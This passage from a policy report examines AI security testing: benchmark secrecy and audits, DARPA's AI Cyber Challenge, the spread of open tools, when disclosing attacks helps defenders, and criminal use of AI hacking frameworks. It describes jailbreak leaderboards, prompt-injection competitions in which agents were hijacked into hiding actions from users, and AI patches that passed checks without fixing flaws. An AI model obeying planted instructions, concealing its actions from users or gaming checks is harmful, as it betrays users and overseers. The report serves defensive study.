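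This result depends heavily on how the simulation represents privacy. The simulation gives private items different weights from public ones, and uses that one difference to represent contamination, training towards the test and deliberately tricky questions. Changing only the secrecy while keeping the weights the same produced no consistent pattern. In the fixed-rule runs, rescoring the same abilities with the new weights accounted for 93% to 96% of the change, so the market's reaction to privacy contributed very little. The market did have an effect earlier in the run, because investment shaped which abilities were strong by the end.

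Other choices also affect the count. If only the most safety-conscious consumers were included, four of the 13 benchmarks would switch between narrowing and widening. Dave and colleagues didn't test whether any real benchmark behaves this way, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses.

MLCommons could check whether newer systems have learned from AILuminate's public practice prompts by first running both halves of the benchmark on systems trained before those prompts came out. These older systems should do about equally well on each half if the halves measure the same thing. If they do, and a newer system does better on the public half, it has probably learned from the practice prompts. With 12,000 prompts in each half, the comparison could detect a difference of about one percentage point, assuming the prompts are independent and about 90% of the answers are safe.

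### Keeping a test useful for longer

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the live items private while publishing how the benchmark works, including who governs it, how experts write the items, how they check for contamination and when they retire old items. Their model describes a benchmark's validity from one period to the next as

next validity = (1 − depreciation) × current validity + renewal.

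If a benchmark's validity starts at 100 and falls by 40% a year, it will be down to 36 after two years without renewal. Keeping it at 100 would take 40 points of new material every year. If privacy cut the annual loss to 20%, the benchmark would still need renewal, but only 20 points a year. The model also assumes that an open procedure improves renewal by making the owner more accountable, which is plausible, though the paper doesn't test it.

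Test questions are hard to keep private when the model runs on its developer's machines. The evaluator has to send the questions there, and after the first test their secrecy depends on the developer not keeping or using them. An open-weight model avoids this problem because it can run on the evaluator's own machines.

Regular renewal also works for public tests if new items arrive before developers have learned the old ones. Turnover can be quick. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* ranks AI models using an index of nine tests and lists 14 others as "legacy evaluations", including GPQA Diamond, which NIST used in its February 2026 study of statistical methods. When tests are replaced often, old and new scores may not be comparable, as with the version changes in Inspect Evals. Evaluators can link an old test to its replacement by running both on the same systems for a while,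 but this adds to the cost.

Another option is to generate new tasks for each test. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, built software that combines more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 for Grok 4.5.

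Random generation has a statistical advantage over a hand-picked set of attacks because it samples from a known population. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of the attacks the software would generate at random are universal jailbreaks. This limit doesn't cover techniques the software lacks. Random attacks are also a slow way to find weaknesses. On Grok 4.5, they produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while half as many expert-guided attacks produced 385. A generator can supply new combinations indefinitely, but people still have to add techniques and work out which combinations are dangerous.

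### Who checks the custodian?

A custodian is an organisation that holds the private items, runs the tests and publishes the results. CAISSI (formerly CAISI) has taken on part of this role with the company Scale AI. Their first joint benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry with both good and harmful uses. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need tests the models have never been exposed to.

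A government body has less reason than a developer to favor a particular model, but its partners may have interests of their own. Scale sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought almost half of the company in 2025. Epoch AI has acknowledged that OpenAI paid for much of the original FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. Staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which make AI models, helped produce version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. None of this shows that anyone tampered with a result, but outsiders can't rule out tampering by reading the test. Dave and colleagues mention that some independent evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own work, covering access to models, payments that depend on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside.

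MLCommons lets only authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence behind version 1.0. This is better than complete secrecy, as long as MLCommons doesn't choose auditors likely to approve of its work. The auditors should also select the items at random, because a custodian that picks the sample can leave out items that reflect badly on its work.

An audit like this needn't expose much of the test. When 42% of a benchmark's problems contain errors, a random sample of ten has a 99.6% chance of including at least one flawed problem. Even an auditor who recognised only half the errors would have about a 90% chance of finding one. A few mathematicians with no connection to Epoch or OpenAI might have discovered errors in FrontierMath well before June 2026 by checking ten problems.

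The custodian can also prove that it hasn't changed the questions by publishing a hash of the test before testing begins. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file, and changing even one word of the test would change it. Goel and colleagues include a registry of hashes among the records that companies should keep for auditors. The hash doesn't show whether the questions are good, but the custodian can publish the items and logs after retiring the items, so that anyone can check the questions and the old scores. Outsiders would find errors late, but the retired items would no longer need to be secret.

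## How do open tools and specifications spread across sectors?

Even if a tool is free to download, it reaches hospitals, banks and tax offices only when someone in each place hears of it, gets it working with existing systems, and learns to interpret the results.

### How a tool reaches new users

Open tools spread most simply when people reuse them without having to buy anything. In July 2024, NIST released Dioptra, free software that helps people measure how certain attacks degrade an AI system. An engineer at a bank can try it immediately, whereas a commercial product may first need a budget request and a contract. Developers also choose the same free components without consulting each other. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the code of seven rival teams in a US government competition and found that five had used LiteLLM, an open program that passes requests to different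 companies' language models.

Tools spread further when they share an agreed way of connecting to each other. Google's OSS-Fuzz tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs, and more than 1,000 projects have adopted its standard packaging format. Connecting seven bug-finding systems to 1,000 projects one pair at a time would take 7,000 adaptations. With the common format it takes 1,007, and project maintainers have already done 1,000 of them. Inspect Evals, the shared repository of benchmarks, saves its users work for the same reason.

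When a tool almost fits, people can modify a copy, as the US institute did with AgentDojo. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* presents open-source software that others could adapt in the same way. The software uses a language model to check each cited claim in an AI agent's report against the source passage. NIST expects the same process to work for cybersecurity standards, legal documents and scientific papers. So far the software is a demonstrator, and its worked example uses a computer science textbook, so a law firm would have to test for itself how well the model judges claims about contracts.

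Methods also spread when people change jobs. Reva Schwartz led NIST's ARIA programme, which combined tests of models with red teaming and trials by ordinary users. She later moved to the company Civitaas Insights and was the lead author of *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that recommends red teaming and field trials for AI in education, finance and healthcare. Nobody counts this kind of spread the way websites count downloads, so it is hard to measure.

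Finally, governments can spread a tool or test through public procurement. If a tax office buys only AI assistants that pass a certain hijacking test, suppliers have a reason to run the test and fix any weaknesses it reveals, and their private-sector customers then get the fixes too.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, planned for wide adoption from early in its AI Cyber Challenge. It ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government health research agency. It offered $29.5 million in prizes and required finalists to agree to release their systems (DARPA, 2024).

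Teams built "cyber reasoning systems", programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. The targets were ordinary open-source projects, many of which AI systems depend on. A system first looks for an input that makes the target software crash or misbehave, which proves the flaw is real. It then writes a patch, rebuilds the software, and checks that the same input no longer causes the failure and that the project's own tests still pass.

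Part of the search uses fuzzing, an older technique that tries vast numbers of altered inputs. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reran the final's challenges with fuzzing alone, under ideal conditions. It triggered 30 of the 40 flaws the organisers had planted in C programs, but only four of the 23 in Java programs. Many of the Java flaws needed an input with a strict structure, such as a valid spreadsheet, which random changes rarely produce. A language model can infer the required structure from the code. Six of the seven finalists' systems each found between seven and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed.

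The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, and could not touch its system once it was running. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA originally gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it. The text still describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it is a share of all 63. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

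The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for them. The maintainers of one project had found and fixed one of these flaws in parallel. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the organisers' database, count 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched, perhaps because the organisers confirmed more after DARPA's announcement.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task can be a proof, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle of related findings, so $152 isn't the cost of repairing a flaw. The same slides put total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws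 the teams patched, including the real ones. One team working alone would probably have paid less per patch, since the seven teams often repaired the same flaw separately. Neither average includes the engineers' salaries during two years of development.

### What happened to the released systems

All seven finalists agreed to release their systems under recognised open-source licences, and four released theirs on the day of the announcement. By March 2026 all seven had published their code, but only some had given outsiders a way to run it without the competition's cloud services. The table combines the scores from Zhang and colleagues with what Chin and colleagues found in the released code.

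| Team | System | Final score | Local version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 392.8 | None |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 219.4 | Standalone version |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 210.7 | Standalone version |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | Standalone version |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 135.9 | Installation guide |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 105.0 | None |
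| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 9.6 | None |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability, so the scores are weak evidence of whose techniques were best. For example, Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, took up about a terabyte of disk space once built, which may be why the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through. A system that applied fairly basic techniques without breaking down could have finished in the top three.

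Chin and colleagues call the released systems "largely unusable" outside their original teams. Atlantis, the winner, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage on a cloud setup that the organisers had since shut down. Each team also built its own version of the same supporting software, such as controls on language-model spending, and nobody could easily combine the best bug finder from one system with the best patcher from another. The systems are also largely unmaintained, according to a slide in OpenSSF's *OSS-CRS* (2026).

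OSS-CRS is an attempt to solve this with a shared interface. A bug-finding system that follows its rules can run on an ordinary machine, work on any project in the OSS-Fuzz format, and exchange findings with other systems. Chin and colleagues moved three parts of Atlantis to it in about eight person-days, leaving out some secondary components. They ran it on one 32-core machine, with a limit of 24 hours and a language-model budget of $50 per project. It found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them severe, in eight projects. By the time they wrote the paper, maintainers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed another.

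Eight days is a short time, but most of the group works at Georgia Tech, which was part of Team Atlanta. Engineers at a water company who had never seen the code would need longer. The paper also covers only one finalist's system, and the others may be harder to move.

In April 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, adopted OSS-CRS as a project. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that Team Atlanta had by then used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP.

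DARPA and ARPA-H set aside $1.4 million for finalists who applied their technology to important real-world software. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects and received $830,000, or $10,000 per vulnerability. Theori, one of the finalists, now sells a system called Xint but has signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Theori researcher Tyler Nighswander says some firms don't see how the technology would work in their environment, some think their own staff are sufficient, and others are interested but can't get permission.

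Most documented users of the cyber reasoning systems are the teams that built them. Their repairs to other software have probably spread much further than the systems' own code. When a team fixes a flaw in the database SQLite, everyone who installs the next version gets the fix, including hospitals that would never run a cyber reasoning system.

### Medical devices

Health is a more direct case of adoption. Trail of Bits works with the US Department of Health and Human Services to look for flaws in medical devices, and Cybersecurity Dive describes this work as the biggest success so far in reaching critical infrastructure. Michael Brown, an engineer at the company, says the project has fixed many vulnerabilities, though the article gives no number.

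Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for medical devices instead of reusing Buttercup. Buttercup analyzes source code, the text that programmers write, but the software inside a medical device usually comes as binary code, which is much harder for language models to interpret. The company mainly brought its staff's experience and government contacts to the health work, and a hospital supplier could not have got these by downloading Buttercup.

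### Testing and buying in government

Agencies that want to use AI can share the work of testing models instead of each testing the same ones. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, runs a platform called USAi where agencies can try out AI tools such as chat assistants and code generators for free. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using it by June, with another 16 due to join by the end of the year.

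In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with CAISI to improve testing on the platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* connects the agreement to federal procurement. According to MeriTalk, CAISI will choose benchmarks, interpret the results and carry out hands-on tests. ExecutiveGov reports that the plans also include guidelines for testing systems before agencies deploy them and tools for measuring their performance afterwards, with security among the properties to assess. The effect of these plans on the market will depend on whether agencies refuse to buy systems that perform badly.

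A shared benchmark can't cover every agency's risks. An office that handles disability claims might want to know whether an applicant could get its AI assistant to approve a claim by hiding instructions in a medical letter. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft method for building such tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes four stages that lead from an organisation's objectives to a customised assessment. The assessment puts AI systems through "events" and tools that produce data on "blocks", each tied to something the organisation wants to measure.

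The claims office might decide to measure how well its assistant resists hidden instructions. In one event, staff could submit 200 fictional claims, some with instructions planted in the letters, while an open tool such as Inspect records what the assistant does. Another office could keep the structure and replace the letters with its own documents. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 6 October 2026, so there has been little time to test the method.

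Custom tests need people who can design them and interpret the results. Schwartz and colleagues argue that many organisations lack the skills to turn evidence from real use, such as complaints and user reviews, into changes to an AI product. They also point out that benchmarks rarely define what score would be adequate for a particular policy. The claims office may therefore get a result of 4% and have nobody who can judge whether that is acceptable. The TEVV-Athlon method could make the work more orderly, but it requires more of an agency's staff than a ready-made benchmark does.

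### Does procurement spread open source?

The best evidence comes from software in general. In September 2012, the French government told its agencies to favour open-source software when buying technology, mainly to save money. Frank Nagle, who co-wrote the $8.8 trillion estimate of open source's value, studied the consequences in *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (2019). He compared France with other European countries before and after the change, a design known as difference-in-differences:

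effect = change in France − average change in the comparison countries.

The subtraction removes any growth in open source contributions that happened everywhere in those years. Nagle estimated that the policy led to nearly 600,000 extra contributions a year from France, which would have cost about $20 million a year to buy from paid programmers. The number of French companies using open source rose by 0.6% to 5.4% a year, the number of new IT firms by 9% to 18%, and IT employment by 6.6% to 14%. Software patents fell by 5% to 16% a year.

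The design assumes that, without the procurement rule, France would have changed in the same way as its neighbours. That assumption is questionable for the new firms, because the government also launched La French Tech, a programme to promote start-ups, in 2013. The rise in contributions is easier to connect to the rule, because it gave agencies and their suppliers a new reason to improve the software they used.

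In *Open source software and global entrepreneurship* (2023), Wright, Nagle and Greenstein studied many countries and found that greater participation in GitHub led to more new technology firms the following year. A thriving technology industry could increase both participation and the number of new firms, so they tried to isolate the effect of participation with instrumental variables, which are outside influences on participation that shouldn't affect new firms in any other way. They also found that participation added to a country's existing advantages and did not substitute for them.

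The two studies make it plausible that a government could increase the use of open AI security tools by favouring them in its purchases, although neither study covers AI tools. Because neither measures security, they don't show that the systems the government bought would be harder to attack.

### Identity security in companies

A company's security staff need to know who can access what. When an employee leaves, the personnel department may close their file while their cloud account stays open. The information is spread across products from different suppliers, and some companies now use AI agents to combine it.

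*Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) tests such agents. Companies won't publish their real access records, so the benchmark uses a fictional company in three sizes, from about 75 to 2,000 employees. The company's records fill 44 tables modelled on eight kinds of product, including Amazon's cloud and Google Workspace. Of the benchmark's 127 tasks, 50 require the agent to combine information from different products.

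In one task, an agent has to find which former employees still have single sign-on access to Amazon's cloud. It gets a list of the tables and their columns, but not how they relate. It has to work out that an email address in the personnel table identifies the same person as an address in the cloud table, write a database query that joins the two tables, and report the names. Two language models from different companies then compare its answer with a reference answer.

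The benchmark is mostly public, so its contents could end up in agents' training data. Its owners can generate a new fictional company to make memorised names useless, though agents can still overfit to the table layout and the 127 questions. A bank could also convert its own records to the same format and run the grading models on its own machines, letting it use the shared test without revealing who has access to what.

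Like the hacking puzzles in the governments' joint exercise, the benchmark tests an agent's skill at security work, not its resistance to hijacking. Engelberg and colleagues work for Sola Security, a company in the same field. Their paper describes the benchmark's design but has no results section and documents no adoption by other companies.

Some tasks also depict products differently from how they really work. In one, the agent must find which applications in Okta, a login service, have a setting called "mfa_required" turned off. The real Okta has no such setting for individual applications and controls extra login checks through its sign-on policies. Engelberg and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. An agent could answer the test question correctly and still look in the wrong place at a company that uses Okta.

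### Everyone gets the same mistakes

Open tools can also spread errors from one sector to another. The automated checks on patches can miss bad ones, because a patch can stop the crash and pass the project's tests while leaving the real flaw in place or breaking something else. Diecks reports that OSS-CRS researchers reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that 20% to 40% were wrong despite passing every automated check.

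Zhang and colleagues give examples of faulty patches from the AI Cyber Challenge. When a program ran forever, AI agents often added an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Another patch prevented a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. When the researchers had the coding agent Claude Code repair the planted flaws, 20 of the 53 patches that passed the automated checks were wrong. The more accurate finalists still had error rates of 16% to 21%.

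Repeating the same check adds little protection, as when two laboratories share a faulty scorer. Suppose a check accepts 30% of bad patches. If a second check had unrelated weaknesses, only 9% of bad patches would pass both, but running the first check twice would still let through 30%. Similarly, if USAi's shared tests leave out a kind of attack, more than 25 agencies may all miss it, whereas 25 separate teams would probably not all have forgotten it.

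OSS-CRS can reduce the problem by collecting patches from several systems and selecting the one most likely to be correct. According to Diecks, this does at least as well as the best single system. It can't help when every system produces a wrong patch, which is more likely if they all use the same language model or the same incomplete tests. OpenSSF therefore wants people to review findings and patches before they reach maintainers, but skilled reviewers are scarce too.

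## Do openly shared security tools help attackers or defenders more?

When a security tool is free to download, hospitals and tax offices can use it, and so can anyone who wants to break into them. Whether it should be published depends on the marginal effect, meaning how much publication adds to what attackers and defenders could already do, and how quickly each side can use it.

Suppose a researcher finds a hostile email that hijacks an assistant used at 1,000 companies. If she keeps quiet, the weakness will last another year, but it only matters if attackers also know about it. If the probability that they do is q, the expected exposure is 12,000q company-months. If she publishes, attackers learn the trick at once and each company takes three months to install a fix, so the exposure is 3,000 company-months. Publishing therefore reduces the exposure when q is above 25%. If she privately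 warns the companies two months before publishing, the expected exposure is 2,000q + 1,000 company-months, which is lower than if she keeps quiet when q is above 10%.

These numbers are invented, but the same considerations apply to real tools. The case for publishing is stronger when attackers probably know the trick already, when defenders act quickly, and when defenders get a head start. If the companies needed a full year to install the fix, publishing could never reduce their exposure.

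### Swire's account of disclosure

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks when each of them is right. His answer depends on how much disclosure helps each side:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
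| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A map of a minefield belongs in the military cell because it would show an enemy where to walk, and the army that laid the mines already has a copy. Warnings that banks send each other about a new kind of fraud belong in the information-sharing cell. Criminals could learn from these warnings too, so the banks have a reason to limit who receives them.

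Swire argues that secrecy works best the first time someone attacks. A hidden trap may stop the first intruder, but an attacker can often easily probe a computer system thousands of times and learn from each failure. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption all face repeated attacks. So does an email assistant, because anyone can keep sending it messages.

Swire doesn't conclude that openness is always better. The open-source view assumes that disclosure tells attackers little, improves the design of defences and spreads those defences to other people, and any of these can be false. Publishing a password, for example, helps only the thief. Swire also compares the view to the strongest theory of efficient markets, in which share prices reflect all information, public or not. A post on the security blog Shostack + Friends objects that information also circulates in restricted groups and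 in an underground market, so attackers may know enough about a flaw without knowing everything. In the example above, publication can make sense even if q is below 100%.

A scanner like garak is fairly well suited to open release. It mostly packages attacks that researchers have already described. Having them in one place helps defenders more than attackers, because a defender wants to check for all of them while an attacker needs only one that works.

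A dataset of new attacks that work on current products belongs under information sharing. Once the products have changed, it becomes more suitable for public release.

Swire's analysis is harder to apply to open-weight models because it concerns revealing facts about a defence, whereas a model can also do some of the attacker's work. These models help both attackers and defenders, and once the weights are public, nobody can restrict them to defenders.

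### What criminals use

Criminals have used published testing tools for years. Companies authorise penetration testers to try to break into their systems, and the testers often use a framework that includes a server for controlling the computers they have entered. In 2020, the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 control servers that criminals used. About a quarter of them ran one of two testing frameworks, with 1,441 running Cobalt Strike and 1,122 running Metasploit, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*.

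Unlike Metasploit, which is open source, Cobalt Strike is a commercial product whose maker screens buyers. Criminals commonly run pirated copies anyway, so selling a tool only to approved customers doesn't reliably stop others from using it. Cobalt Strike was still the dominant offensive security tool on malicious servers in Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review*.

An open-source rival called Sliver has since overtaken Cobalt Strike in at least one count. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) reports a 58% rise for Sliver, while the total number of control servers fell 30% to 14,952. This looks more like criminals switching tools than a free tool creating new crime, although server counts don't measure how much damage each server did.

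AI-driven versions of these frameworks are newer. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) describes an open framework that lets a language model direct security tools. Within hours of its release, criminals on underground forums were discussing how to use it against newly announced flaws, which SC Media says were in Citrix network equipment. Some claimed that it made attacks much faster, but they had a reason to boast, and forum posts don't show that an attack worked.

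### A campaign against firewalls

In a better-documented case, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, a report by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes an individual or small group with limited skills, probably after money, who relied on at least two commercial AI services. The attacker didn't need a flaw in the firewalls, because the victims had left login pages open to the internet and protected them with weak passwords and no second authentication step.

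Once inside, the attacker used well-known open-source tools. AWS warns that finding such tools on a network doesn't prove a break-in, since professional testers use them too. This dual use makes intruders harder to distinguish from authorised staff.

Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, then examined a server that Amazon had linked to the campaign. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that the server was running CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform that uses AI to coordinate more than 100 security tools. The server had also exchanged traffic with FortiGate devices. The Hacker News (2026) concluded that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI to carry out the attacks.

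That's plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. AWS doesn't mention CyberStrikeAI, and Team Cymru last saw it on that server on 30 January, nearly three weeks before the campaign ended. Nobody has published a record of CyberStrikeAI breaking into one of the firewalls.

Assured (2026) attributes the attack to other tools, reporting that the attacker was using HexStrike in December 2025 but within eight weeks had replaced it with a custom system that used models such as DeepSeek and Claude to generate attack plans. Someone who can build a replacement that quickly would probably have managed without HexStrike, perhaps after a delay. But the attacker may have learned from HexStrike what to build, in which case the free tool contributed more than its short use suggests.

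Team Cymru found 21 internet addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February, and expects its use to grow quickly. That is a small number, and some of the addresses may belong to legitimate testers. The company also assesses that the tool's China-based developer has some ties to the Chinese government. Part of its reasoning is that an award from a state-run vulnerability database was listed on the developer's profile and later removed. Even if the developer has such ties, they don't connect the Russian-speaking attacker to China.

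In a separate case, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had stronger evidence linking the tools to the attack because it recovered a session from May 2026. The attacker ran a customised version of Hermes Agent, a framework for building agents, with a DeepSeek model. Unit 42 couldn't recover any human instructions after the initial task, so how much of the work the agent did alone is uncertain.

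Criminals have also used closed products. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, in campaigns lasting weeks. Removing every open tool wouldn't have stopped these campaigns. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* found that attackers used AI more to speed up existing methods than to run fully autonomous attacks.

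Ordinary precautions also repeatedly stopped the FortiGate attacker, whose notes record failures against systems whose owners had installed updates and closed unnecessary connections. The attacker usually then moved on to easier victims. Free scanners help with this kind of basic maintenance, so a small company that runs one may gain more from it than this attacker did.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

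An open-weight model can give an attacker the skill to handle an unfamiliar system, which a scanner can't. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking abilities of open and closed models. It puts open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

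The estimate comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from work a technically minded novice could do to problems that need over ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, the model that Hugging Face used to analyse its break-in, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

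The other test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even then. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than the headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The simulated networks also have no staff trying to stop the intruder.

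The models also differ in price. On tasks that both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28 at advertised prices, though real costs may differ. The same budget would therefore cover about 45 times as many of these tasks with V4-Pro. Defenders can save money too, but attackers may benefit more from cheap attempts because they can fail on most of their targets and still achieve their goal.

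The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and improve the model's safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses most of these options on release. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of the open models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when the testers repeated the request.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without the safeguards. That time is more useful to defenders who can change their systems quickly. A company that installs updates every month gets four to seven rounds in that time. The FortiGate victims could have set stronger passwords and turned on two-factor authentication within days. But a hospital may run the same medical device for years, and flaws can last for years even in software as carefully audited as OpenBSD.

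The gap between closed and open-weight models is also measured from the closed model's release, whether or not a particular defender can use that model. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the usual gap held, an open-weight model would match them between August and November 2026, though AISI warns that its results can't predict this. AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing.

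### Releasing some attacks and withholding others

People who collect attacks can publish part of what they collect and withhold the rest. Gray Swan AI, which sells security testing, organised a red-teaming competition that shows one way to do this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models.

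Each contestant wrote text for one place that an attacker might control, such as an email or a web page. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

The contestants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so real attackers would usually find it harder. But a persistent attacker needs only one success, and contestants succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and against Gemini in all of them.

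The organisers divided the material as follows:

| Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The test environment, the scoring software and 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL |
| AI companies that took part | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| UK AISI and US CAISI | The full data |

The organisers tried a sample of 2,679 successful attacks on every model to see which were most dangerous. The 44 in the sample that had broken Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had broken Qwen never worked on Opus. Publishing the attacks on Opus, the strongest model, would therefore have endangered users of nearly every model, whereas attacks on a weak model mostly threaten other weak models.

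In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) calls the 95 public attacks safe to publish because none of them worked on a closed model. They may not be safe for a company that uses Qwen to read its email, or for users of other open-weight models with similar weaknesses. Such companies can at least test their own systems with the published attacks. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, isn't among the AI companies the paper names as helping to design the scenarios, so it may have received less information about its own model than some competitors did.

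The competition gives evidence both for and against hiding the rest. The researchers found five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes, including one that worked on nine models in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Four of the five families each came from a single contestant, which suggests that most attackers don't know them yet, so q is low and publication would reveal a lot to them. Secrecy can stop thousands of people from copying a good attack. But contestants kept finding successful attacks at a steady rate until the end, and secrecy can't stop skilled people from inventing new ones.

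Keeping attacks secret should also become less useful as companies replace their models. In the repeat tests, the sampled attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Gray Swan plans new competitions every quarter, so it could publish older attacks once they no longer work on models in common use. Until then, researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full set for them, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the US centre will use the data to improve its own measurements.

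### Paying to know first

0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, has a different way of deciding what to withhold. It pays outside researchers for new attacks on AI systems and turns them into automated tests. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announced the open-source release of 0DIN's scanner, which builds on garak. The release included 179 tests from the wider community and six from 0DIN's bounty programme. Customers of the paid edition also get nearly 500 tests for attacks that 0DIN hasn't yet disclosed.

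In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire (2006) distinguishes between secrecy that keeps information from attackers and secrecy that helps an organisation compete. 0DIN could have both motives. Keeping an attack secret gives the model's developer time to fix the vulnerability, and selling early notice of attacks helps pay the researchers who find new ones.

But if security were the only concern, 0DIN would give early notice to whoever could prevent the most harm, such as the model's developer or a hospital with an exposed assistant. Selling it gives priority to those who can pay. A dishonest customer could also get nearly 500 working attacks by buying a subscription, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how well 0DIN vets its buyers.

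Mozilla writes that keeping its tools private would make 0DIN "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker." The same argument applies to the tests it still withholds, once developers have had time to respond. Mozilla has promised to add tests to the open collection as it discloses the attacks, and 0DIN accepts and credits contributions from outsiders. If Mozilla set a fixed deadline for releasing each test, outsiders could more easily tell whether it was delaying release for security or to help sales.

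### Verified access and the defenders it leaves out

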